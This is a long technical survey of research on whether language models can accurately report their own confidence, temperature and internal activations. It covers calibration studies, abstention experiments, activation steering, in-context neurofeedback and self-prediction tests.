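Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions. It assigns a probability of 0.62 to each answer it picks, gets 80 right, and says it is 90% confident whenever someone asks. Its assigned probability, accuracy and stated confidence are three separate numbers. The table shows how far different replies would be from the assigned probability and the accuracy.

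| Stated confidence | Distance from the model's own probability | Distance from the share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 points | 18 points |
| 80% | 18 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 28 points | 10 points |

Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 62% to each answer in a set, and 80% of those answers are correct. If it reported 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated but would misstate its own probability by 18 points. It could have learned the 80% figure from graded practice questions, without any access to its probabilities. A report of 62% would describe its policy exactly, but a user who took that figure as the chance of a correct answer would double-check too many answers.

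Users mostly care whether an answer is correct, so most research compares stated confidence with correctness. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, trains models to favour the confidence level that best matches whether their answers are correct. If this training succeeded completely, the model in the example would say 80%.

Researchers use two measures, expected calibration error and AUROC. To calculate expected calibration error, they group answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, a stated confidence of 90% gives an error of 0.10. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that gives 80% confidence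 for every answer and gets 80% of them right has a calibration error of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to score its own confidence on 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension. The calibration error was only 0.07, but the model used just eight different scores, and their AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance level. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had a worse calibration error, 0.11, but a much better AUROC, 0.80. A company that automated every answer with a self-score above 0.5 would have accepted almost all the answers, including most of the wrong ones.

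*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a model that predicts real events and states a probability for each answer. The stated probabilities ranked its forecasts fairly well (AUROC of about 0.76) but were too high. Forecasts given 93% came true 70% of the time, and those given 75% came true 44% of the time.

None of these figures shows whether a model reports the probability it assigned. Finding out requires comparing the report with the assigned probability, which surprisingly few studies do.

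### Questions about sentences

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of models without special training, in their work on knowledge of language. They used 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network).

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one grammatical and the other not. They measured a model's preference within each pair in two ways. First, they measured it directly by subtracting one sentence's log-probability from the other's. If a model gives "The cats sleep" a log-probability of −20 and "The cats sleeps" −23, the difference is 3, which makes the first sentence about 20 times as likely as the second. Second, they asked the model, with prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and compared the log-probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They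 used eight prompts and averaged over both orders of the sentences, since models often favour whichever option comes first.

Models did well by both methods, but the pairs they found hard often differed between the two. Cohen's kappa for the two sets of answers was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the test of introspection, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. On these, the correlation between a model's answers and what its own probabilities favoured never exceeded 0.25.

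A weak correlation could still reflect some self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues also compared each model's answers with every other model's probabilities. A model that reads its own probabilities should predict them better than it predicts those of a very similar model. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version trained from a different random seed, or of another model in the same family. The correlation was significantly lower only when the answers were compared with an unrelated model's probabilities, and then by about 0.03. When Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, models predicted themselves slightly worse than expected.

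The second experiment tested word prediction, the task language models train on, instead of grammar. For each of 4,000 passages, models chose between two possible next words. A quarter of the passages came from Wikipedia and a quarter from recent news. The rest were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words, where no continuation is correct and two models have less reason to agree. Song and colleagues also found no sign here that a model had special access to its own probabilities, even when they looked only at the largest models.

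This is good evidence about where the answers came from, but weaker evidence about what models can report, because the prompts asked which sentence was better English or which word was a better continuation, not which one the model found more probable. A model could answer the grammar question from what it has read about grammar. Models with 70 billion parameters or more seem to have done something like this, since their answers were more accurate than their probabilities. Geiping's models learned to report token probabilities after training on questions about them, so the architecture doesn't rule it out. Song and colleagues also allow that larger, closed models might do better.

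### The dispute over temperature

Another way to test self-report is to ask a model about its decoding settings. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually replied that it had none, and sometimes confused the question with one about body temperature. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

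At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered that its temperature was "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, noted the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH". Both answers were right, and the temperature had affected them through the style of the sentence, which is enough to count as introspection under the paper's lightweight definition. The paper presents these as examples, and states that the model wasn't always right and that its accuracy wasn't measured.

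Song and colleagues, in their paper on privileged access, measured it in four newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and specified a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or neither. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs of each prompt.

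All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional animals than for elephants. The style of the text drove the reports, and the prompt influenced style far more than the temperature did.

A second experiment used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. In some trials, the model that wrote a sentence judged its own temperature immediately afterward. In others, the same model or a different one received the sentence and its prompt and judged the temperature from those. The judgments were no better than chance in any of these arrangements, and the models that wrote the sentences did no better than other models.

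*In-Context Neurofeedback* agrees with Song and colleagues, and says that an outside model can infer the temperature from the same text. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the models that wrote the text had no advantage over outside models, since neither group did better than chance.

This does not refute Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because the setting may still affect some reports. But an engineer could not use reports that change when someone adds the word "crazy" to the prompt.

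In principle, a model could better estimate the temperature by using its own probabilities. In 100 choices like the earlier one among A, B and C, the decoder would pick C about 10 times at a temperature of 1, twice at 0.5 and 20 times at 2. If the model could recover its original probabilities for a long text, it could compare them with the tokens the decoder drew and estimate the temperature whatever the style. This wouldn't work well for a single short sentence because it contains too few draws.

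### Stated confidence against token probability

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an influential early attempt to find out what models know about their own answers. They asked a model whether an answer it had proposed was true, and took the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they knew the answer. Both methods worked to some degree.

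The first method replaces one action probability (that of the answer) with another (that of the reply "True"), without asking the model to state a number. The two probabilities can differ widely. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared them in five small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens gave Qwen 7B an AUROC of 0.555, and asking the model to check its answer raised this to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gain was only from 0.593 to 0.667. For TinyLlama, the check lowered the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it tended to give wrong answers more confidence than right ones.

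Later studies compare the answer's token probability with the confidence the model states in words or numbers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares the two in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning, so each answer was a single letter with a well-defined probability. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set covering many subjects.

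The probability of the answer letter predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68 when models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and between 0.53 and 0.65 when they chose from ten verbal labels. Kumaran then used all three signals together to predict correctness. The letter's probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the signals could explain, and the stated measures typically added about 2%. The stated measures did carry some information, because they were better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer.

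*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a wider gap in models that process images as well as text. Ferdous gave two models, each with about 2 billion parameters, 100 photographs of food with four possible names for each. He then repeated the test with copies that were blurred, darkened, tilted or otherwise damaged, for 3,800 predictions in all.

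Qwen2-VL stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. Its stated confidence was usually close to chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC around 0.5, while the average probability of its answer tokens usually scored above 0.9. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence in only one of five trial attempts. Its token probabilities also did better than chance, though less consistently.

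The headline figures need careful interpretation because Qwen2-VL made so few mistakes. On the clean photographs it was right 99 times in 100, so the AUROC of 0.92 for its token probabilities depends on how a single wrong answer ranked against the 99 right ones. Conditions with more errors provide better evidence. With moderately darkened photographs, the model made about eight errors, and the AUROC was 0.92 for token probability and 0.61 for stated confidence. With severe glare, it made about 13 errors, and the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.69.

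The token probabilities also failed on the darkest photographs. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence fell by only about 3 points and its average token probability by about 6. The AUROC was 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 photographs. A model's token probabilities can therefore be as wrong as its stated confidence, and even an accurate report of them would have misled the user here.

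Results for machine translation are different. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, to rate their confidence in individual words or tokens of translations from English into five languages. They compared the ratings with token probabilities and with errors that human annotators had marked. The ratings and the probabilities were about equally bad at finding the errors, but they had little or no correlation with each other and seem to have picked up different mistakes. However, the models rated each translation in a separate conversation and were not told that it was their own, so this tested their judgement of a text more than their memory of writing it.

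*Oops, Wait* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between stated confidence and a measure built from token probabilities in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The measure adds up the probabilities of tokens that tend to appear in correct reasoning and subtracts those of tokens that tend to appear in incorrect reasoning. This is not the probability of the answer, so the correlations don't show that the models report the probabilities they assign to their answers. Two of the three rank correlations are also exactly 1, which would be very unlikely across individual answers, so the paper probably compared a few group averages. Averages can correlate almost perfectly even when the correlation across individual answers is weak.

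### Which probability should the report match?

There are several ways to compute the token probability that these comparisons treat as a fixed fact about the model. Researchers have to decide whether to correct for length and which tokens to count. Alves and Vermeersch got their AUROC of 0.80 by averaging over only the answer's tokens. It fell to 0.64 when they included the rest of the output.

The text before the answer affects the answer's measured probability even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked the model for its best guess and a probability.

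The prompt also affected how well token probability ranked answers. With the bare question, its average AUROC was 0.568, below the 0.702 for stated confidence. With the original prompt, token probability's average rose to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt changed which signal was better, by more than chance could explain. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagree. Kim and Kang note that in 2023 Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated, while in 2024 Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions.

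Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline. For judging self-reports, though, the prompt that produced the answer is a better baseline than the others, because it is part of the situation in which the model chose that answer. A report about the answer should match the probability the model assigned it under that prompt. On that comparison, the token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than the stated figures did, by about 0.055 on average, a much smaller gap than Ferdous found.

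### Why the numbers come apart

This is partly because models use very few numbers. Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of Kumaran's MMLU-Pro questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The error comes from giving the same round number to easy and hard questions. Rounding alone would add little error, since a figure rounded to the nearest ten is off by at most 5 points.

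Decoding can make a model's stated confidence less informative. The stated confidence is a token or two that the decoder picks from a distribution. Suppose that after "Confidence:" a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "90", 0.3 to "60" and 0.3 to "50". Greedy decoding always prints 90, although the average of the distribution is 69. On an easier question the model might give "90" a probability of 0.8, and greedy decoding would still print 90, so the printed number would not show that the two distributions differ.

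Verbal labels may avoid some of the problems with numerical ratings. When Marashian and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rate words with a number from 0 to 1, the calibration error was 0.24. With labels running from "very uncertain" to "very certain", it was 0.09, close to the 0.10 for token probability. In Kumaran's experiment, however, labels ranked answers about as poorly as numbers did.

Another likely cause is that developers train chat models on examples of good replies and on human preferences between replies. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a paper on medical models, cites evidence that this training raises accuracy but also inflates confidence. The training rewards a reply for how it reads to people, so a model can learn when people tend to write "I'm 90% sure" without learning anything about its own probabilities.

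When a model can phrase an answer in several ways, the probability of the answer differs from the probability of any one phrasing. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "It's Canberra" 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.1. If it replies "Canberra" and states a confidence of 90%, that figure matches the total probability of the three correct phrasings but is 50 points higher than the probability of the reply it wrote. Marashian and colleagues make this point about translation, where a token may have a low probability only because several synonyms would fit equally well. Tang and Chen make it about diagnoses, and propose a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text.

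Stated and token confidence can correlate weakly even when a model's self-report is accurate. In free text, the stated confidence may refer to the answer, while the researchers measure the probability of its wording. Single-letter answers without prior reasoning largely avoid this problem, so Kumaran's results are stronger evidence about self-report than those from translation.

Research on activations suggests that a model's stated confidence often comes from something other than its token probabilities. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models automatically evaluate an answer while producing it, store the result in the activations just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. The stored evaluation explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use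 Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predict both stated confidence and token probability, and that neither prediction can be explained by the other. If this is right, the model is reporting an internal state other than the one that determines which token the decoder picks.

The activations also contain information about correctness that the model's stated confidence leaves out. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is correct. In the forecasting model, a probe on one layer had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, though the two ranked forecasts equally well. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that correctness and stated confidence correspond to nearly perpendicular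 directions in a model's activations, so a change along one hardly affects the other. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detect when a model's calculation starts from corrupted input, while its stated confidence works more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looks plausible.

Researchers train a probe on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, an advantage the model lacks. The probe's success shows that information about correctness is present in the model and easy to extract, but not that the model could put it into words. Because the probe is trained to predict correctness rather than the probability the model assigns, a perfect probe in the opening example would output 0.80, not 0.62.

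### Models with closed probabilities

None of these studies compares stated confidence with answer probability in the leading commercial models of 2026. The nearest evidence is Kumaran's test of four reasoning models: a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. In all four, stated confidence was again a better predictor of whether the model would stand by an answer than of whether the answer was correct. This does not show whether stated confidence matches the models' own probabilities.

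Part of the problem is that researchers can't always get a model's token probabilities. Song and colleagues limited their grammar tests to open models because most commercial ones don't release their logits. But Marashian and colleagues say that closed models often return token probabilities along with a list of the most likely alternatives. Kumaran used them for GPT-4o, but describes stated confidence as the only measure available for many widely used models. Token probabilities would also help less with a model that reasons before answering, because the reasoning has often settled the answer before the model writes it.

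Outsiders can still check whether a closed model is calibrated, because that takes only questions with known answers. They can also estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times in fresh conversations. If the model answers A in 62 of 100 runs but reports a 90% chance of answering A each time, its report is wrong, since the typical error of an estimate from 100 runs is only about 5 points. This method works even when the model reasons before answering, and it lets outsiders count different wordings of an answer together.

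A tally of answers over many runs can't show what happened in any single run. It also measures the probabilities after the decoder has adjusted them, rather than the network's own. Suppose the network gives answer A a probability of 70% and the model reports this correctly. An outsider who doesn't know that the temperature is 0.5 will count answer A about 91 times in 100 runs and mark the report as a mistake.

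## Do models use their own confidence without being able to state it?

A model that reports its confidence inaccurately may still act on it. To do so, it only needs its leanings to affect which option it chooses, while reporting a confidence of 46% requires the network to turn some summary of those leanings into the right number.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with greedy decoding and may pass. It produces these logits on an easy question and a hard one.

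| | Best answer | Other answers | Pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | answers |
| Hard question | 1.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | passes |

If the model weren't allowed to pass, its best answer would have a probability of 0.92 on the easy question and 0.46 on the hard one. Someone who knew those figures would correctly say that the model passes when its confidence is low. But the logit for passing is 2 on both questions, and no part of the network has to compute 0.92 or 0.46. The model could reliably pass when its confidence is low and still have no figure to give when asked for one.

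A model's choices can fairly easily depend on its confidence, but it is much harder to show that the model monitors that confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Ackerman let models skip questions. Most models' decisions followed their earlier uncertainty, as measured by token probabilities or correctness, even after he controlled for surface features of the questions. He describes this as at least rudimentary metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking.

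### An option to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and four colleagues, goes further by altering a model's activations and observing how the model then behaves. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on factual questions from SimpleQA, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones.

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence by the probability of the option it chose. They first divided the logits by a temperature that made the probabilities match the share of correct answers on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o this temperature was 4.1, a large adjustment. With only two options, it would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.75 and 0.9999 into 0.90.

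The adjusted figure is no longer the model's own action probability, but it predicted GPT-4o's later behaviour better than the unadjusted probability did, with an R² of 0.153 against 0.063 (R² measures how well a prediction fits, and 1 is perfect). The fit probably improved because the adjustment spreads out values that would otherwise cluster near 1.

In Phase 2, the model got the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. It was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. When its Phase 1 confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

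Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other possible explanations. They measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the answers in different orders. They also measured how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and summarised its topic and wording with a separate language model. The table shows how well each measure predicted GPT-4o's abstentions on its own. (Pseudo-R² is a version of R² for yes-or-no outcomes.)

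| Measure | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording | 0.017 |
| Match with Wikipedia | 0.005 |

With all the measures used together, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as that of any other measure. The combined pseudo-R² was only 0.139, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions remained unexplained. The other measures were also fairly crude. The summary of topic and wording kept 23% of the variation in the original description, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions. A better analysis of the text might have predicted more of the abstentions.

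The other models gave similar results, though their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. For Gemma, GPT-4o's difficulty scores alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.026, and adding Gemma's own confidence raised it to 0.084. Gemma's confidence therefore provided information about its choices that GPT-4o's record on the same questions did not. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

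### Changing the confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention could come from something that influences both. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's activations directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a "high-confidence" direction. They added a small multiple of this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

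Without any change, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. These figures are averages over changes at layers 30 to 40, where the effect was large. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if it was answering questions it would otherwise have skipped.

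This is strong evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their direction may therefore partly represent "answer, don't abstain", and adding it would reduce abstention whether or not the model was tracking how sure it was. They chose this method so that the direction would come from the same situation in which they would apply it. The two groups did differ more in the average probability of the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in that of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). A direction taken from Phase 1, when the model couldn't abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

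Kumaran and colleagues also estimated that 67% of the change's effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when abstaining has a higher probability than every answer. A measure of that shift is bound to account for much of the change in abstention, so the 67% is little additional evidence that Gemma uses its confidence.

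In Phase 4, the prompt set the threshold. It asked the model to judge its confidence silently and to abstain if the figure was below a stated percentage, which varied from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding Phase 1 confidence raised this to 0.241. The model didn't follow the instruction exactly. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

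1.8 × confidence − 98

with both in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

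A model could produce even this result without comparing two numbers. In the example with the "pass" option, a higher threshold in the prompt could raise the logit for passing, and strong evidence for an answer could raise the logit for that answer. The model's choices would then depend on both the threshold and its confidence, as GPT-4o's did.

Kumaran and colleagues' best evidence that abstention depends on more than the adjusted probabilities comes from stated confidence. They showed each model its Phase 1 answer and asked it to rate its confidence verbally. In all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after controlling for the adjusted probabilities, with which they correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The ratings therefore reflect some of what guides the choice, though they predict whether the answer is correct less well than the adjusted probabilities do. Kumaran and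 colleagues think abstention may draw on a separate evaluation of the answer as well as on the strength of the evidence for it, but they acknowledge that their results are only consistent with this account and don't establish it.

Gemma showed no sign of abstaining because of hidden knowledge that an answer was wrong. Once both kinds of confidence were accounted for, the information about correctness in its activations predicted abstention no better than chance. All these results come from factual questions that the models mostly answered with a single token, so we don't yet know whether models that reason at length use confidence the same way.

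### Feedback from a model's own activations

Confidence is useful to a model when it can decline to answer. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can also learn about an internal signal that researchers have chosen. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience. In one use, a volunteer looks at pictures of spiders while a computer calculates a fear score from the volunteer's brain activity and displays it. The volunteer then tries to lower the score.

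For a language model, the feedback appears in the prompt. Li and colleagues ran the model on sentences in which someone describes doing something moral or immoral. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens at one layer and measured how far this average lay along a chosen direction. They calculated this score by multiplying each number in the average by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. If the average were (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. High-scoring sentences got one label and low-scoring ones the other. The prompt then showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences without explaining what the labels meant.

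The model's three tasks were to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would receive a given label, and shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence the researchers had chosen.

They tried the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. They also tried principal components, the directions along which activations vary most across the sentences, ranked from most to least variation. Most of these components have no clear meaning.

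Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels best for the moral direction, where its accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. It was less accurate on the early principal components and least accurate on the later ones. In every case, it fell well short of what an ideal observer of its activations could achieve.

The pattern for control was similar. When models wrote their own sentences, they shifted their activations most along the moral direction and least along the late components. Larger models generally did better, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes reached more extreme scores than it did without instructions to control its activations. The effects were much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in the early layers. Control was also imprecise, since labels based on an early component usually moved that component less than labels based on other directions did.

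Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity, which they call a "metacognitive space". None of the directions they studied was an action probability, though they suggest extending the method to logits.

### Can the text explain the results?

A model could predict many of these labels without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about kindness and those labelled 0 mostly about cruelty, anyone who reads the examples can label the next sentence. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls.

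Before computing the moral direction, the researchers randomly shuffled the "moral" and "immoral" tags. This still gives a definite direction in the model's activations, and a model with access to them could in principle learn to report it. But the new labels no longer match anything obvious in the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

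For the principal components, simple classifiers were trained on the embeddings of the words in each sentence, before any layer of the network had processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The results of both controls were similar for Llama 3.1 70B.

Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026). Steinmetz Yalon's team gave models text that contradicted facts they knew, for instance by naming Rome as the capital of France. The team measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model, sorted the results into three classes and asked the model to predict the class from examples. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifiers, which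 used only the embeddings of pairs like "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were picking up something as simple as how common the names are.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tried an intervention. When they added the activation pattern for the false answer, the model's predictions about its own state shifted accordingly. They took this as preliminary evidence that the model was monitoring its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that a model that computes its prediction from the names would also change it if someone altered the model's representation of one of those names.

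These controls show that the original results don't require privileged access, but not that the models lack it. A classifier's success doesn't show how the language model reached its own predictions. The model may instead have failed on shuffled labels because the shuffled direction captures little of the variation in its activations. Li and colleagues had already found that models report such directions poorly.

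The results of the control tests need a separate explanation, since a model can't choose its words when the researchers supply the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, published in September 2026, suggests that a model may be preparing to write about kindness after it has seen many examples of kind sentences and been told to imitate them. When the researchers replace its reply with another sentence, the activations may still reflect the reply it was preparing.

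### Keeping the sentence fixed

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki and colleagues removed the labelled examples. They told a model to repeat one sentence at every turn and maximize a score between 0 and 100, without telling it what the score measured. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations, for example by estimating how positive the sentence's sentiment was. Someone who saw only the conversation couldn't tell what the model was supposed to change.

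Aoki and colleagues tested whether two Llama and two Qwen models could control their activations. Each session lasted 50 turns. In some sessions a more positive state earned a higher score, in others it earned a lower one, and in the rest the scores were random. If a model could control its activations, they should have become more positive under the first rule than under the reverse rule. The researchers used three sets of sentences and five layers, and measured both the activations and the model's own description of the sentence, for a total of 120 comparisons.

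The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of them. It was always small, less than half the typical spread in activations between sentences. Significant results were more common on sentiment (24 of 40 comparisons) than on true and false statements (8 of 40). On sentiment, activations often became more positive under all three rules, including random scoring. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had no reliable control.

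Forty-five significant results are still far more than chance would produce, but part of the effect might come from feedback rather than control. Suppose that seeing a high score makes a model's activations more positive. If positive states earn high scores, any small rise in positivity raises the score, which raises positivity further. If positive states earn low scores, the same rise lowers the score and dies away. The two conditions would then diverge even if the model couldn't deliberately control its activations. This would fit the concentration of results in the sentiment sentences, though it doesn't explain why one model, Qwen3-8B, produced 19 of the 45.

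*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, tested the text explanation directly by having one model write sentences to raise or lower a score computed from another model's activations. If access to its own activations helps, a model should control its own score better than another equally skilled model can.

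The experiment used 42 scores, most designed to have no obvious connection with the meaning of the text, and scaled them so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a 100-point range. After 20 turns, compared with sessions that showed random scores, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Three other models hardly moved theirs.

However, Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. Baldelli and colleagues used how well each model moved the others' scores, and how easily the others moved its score, to predict how far it should move its own. No model did significantly better than this prediction. Gemma and Qwen had apparently learned from the feedback which sentences moved the scores, something an outsider could also learn. This is better evidence for the text explanation than Singh and colleagues' classifiers provide,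 because here language models succeeded at the task without access to the activations behind the score.

In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues kept the sentence the same and told ten models to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others. After 30 turns, the difference between the scores under the two instructions was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B came next with 1.1 points, followed by Gemma-4-31B with only 0.4. For the other seven models, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining in the prompt how the score worked made no difference for the two Qwen models.

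Since the words were the same in every session, these three models must have processed them differently depending on the instruction and the scores. An effect like that of praise is a less likely explanation here, because the result is an average over many scores, most of which have nothing to do with sentiment. But Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that the random scores in their comparison sessions acted differently under the two instructions. They also don't know how the numbers in the conversation affected the activations, and they don't claim that the models were introspecting.

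## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

Baldelli and colleagues found that language models could steer another model's scores as well as that model could steer its own. Researchers can make the same comparison with forecasts by having model A predict what it would do in some situation and model B predict what A would do. If both have trained on the same record of A's choices and A still forecasts better, A may be using something that B lacks.

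The cross-prediction test compares how well model A predicts its own behaviour with how well model B predicts it from a record of A's past behaviour. Without that record, B would know little about A, so we would expect A to do better. Researchers also have to swap the roles, because A might be the more capable model. If each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, a difference in ability doesn't explain both results.

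### The founding experiment

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues ran the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They first recorded how each model answered ordinary prompts. For example, a model given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked the same model what the second character of its response would be if it received that prompt. For a model that had answered "Togo", the correct answer was "o".

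The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the word "suppose" and just answer the prompt. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, using six sets of tasks, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Other models trained on the same number and mix of examples of a target model's behaviour predicted that behaviour less accurately than the target model did.

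| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

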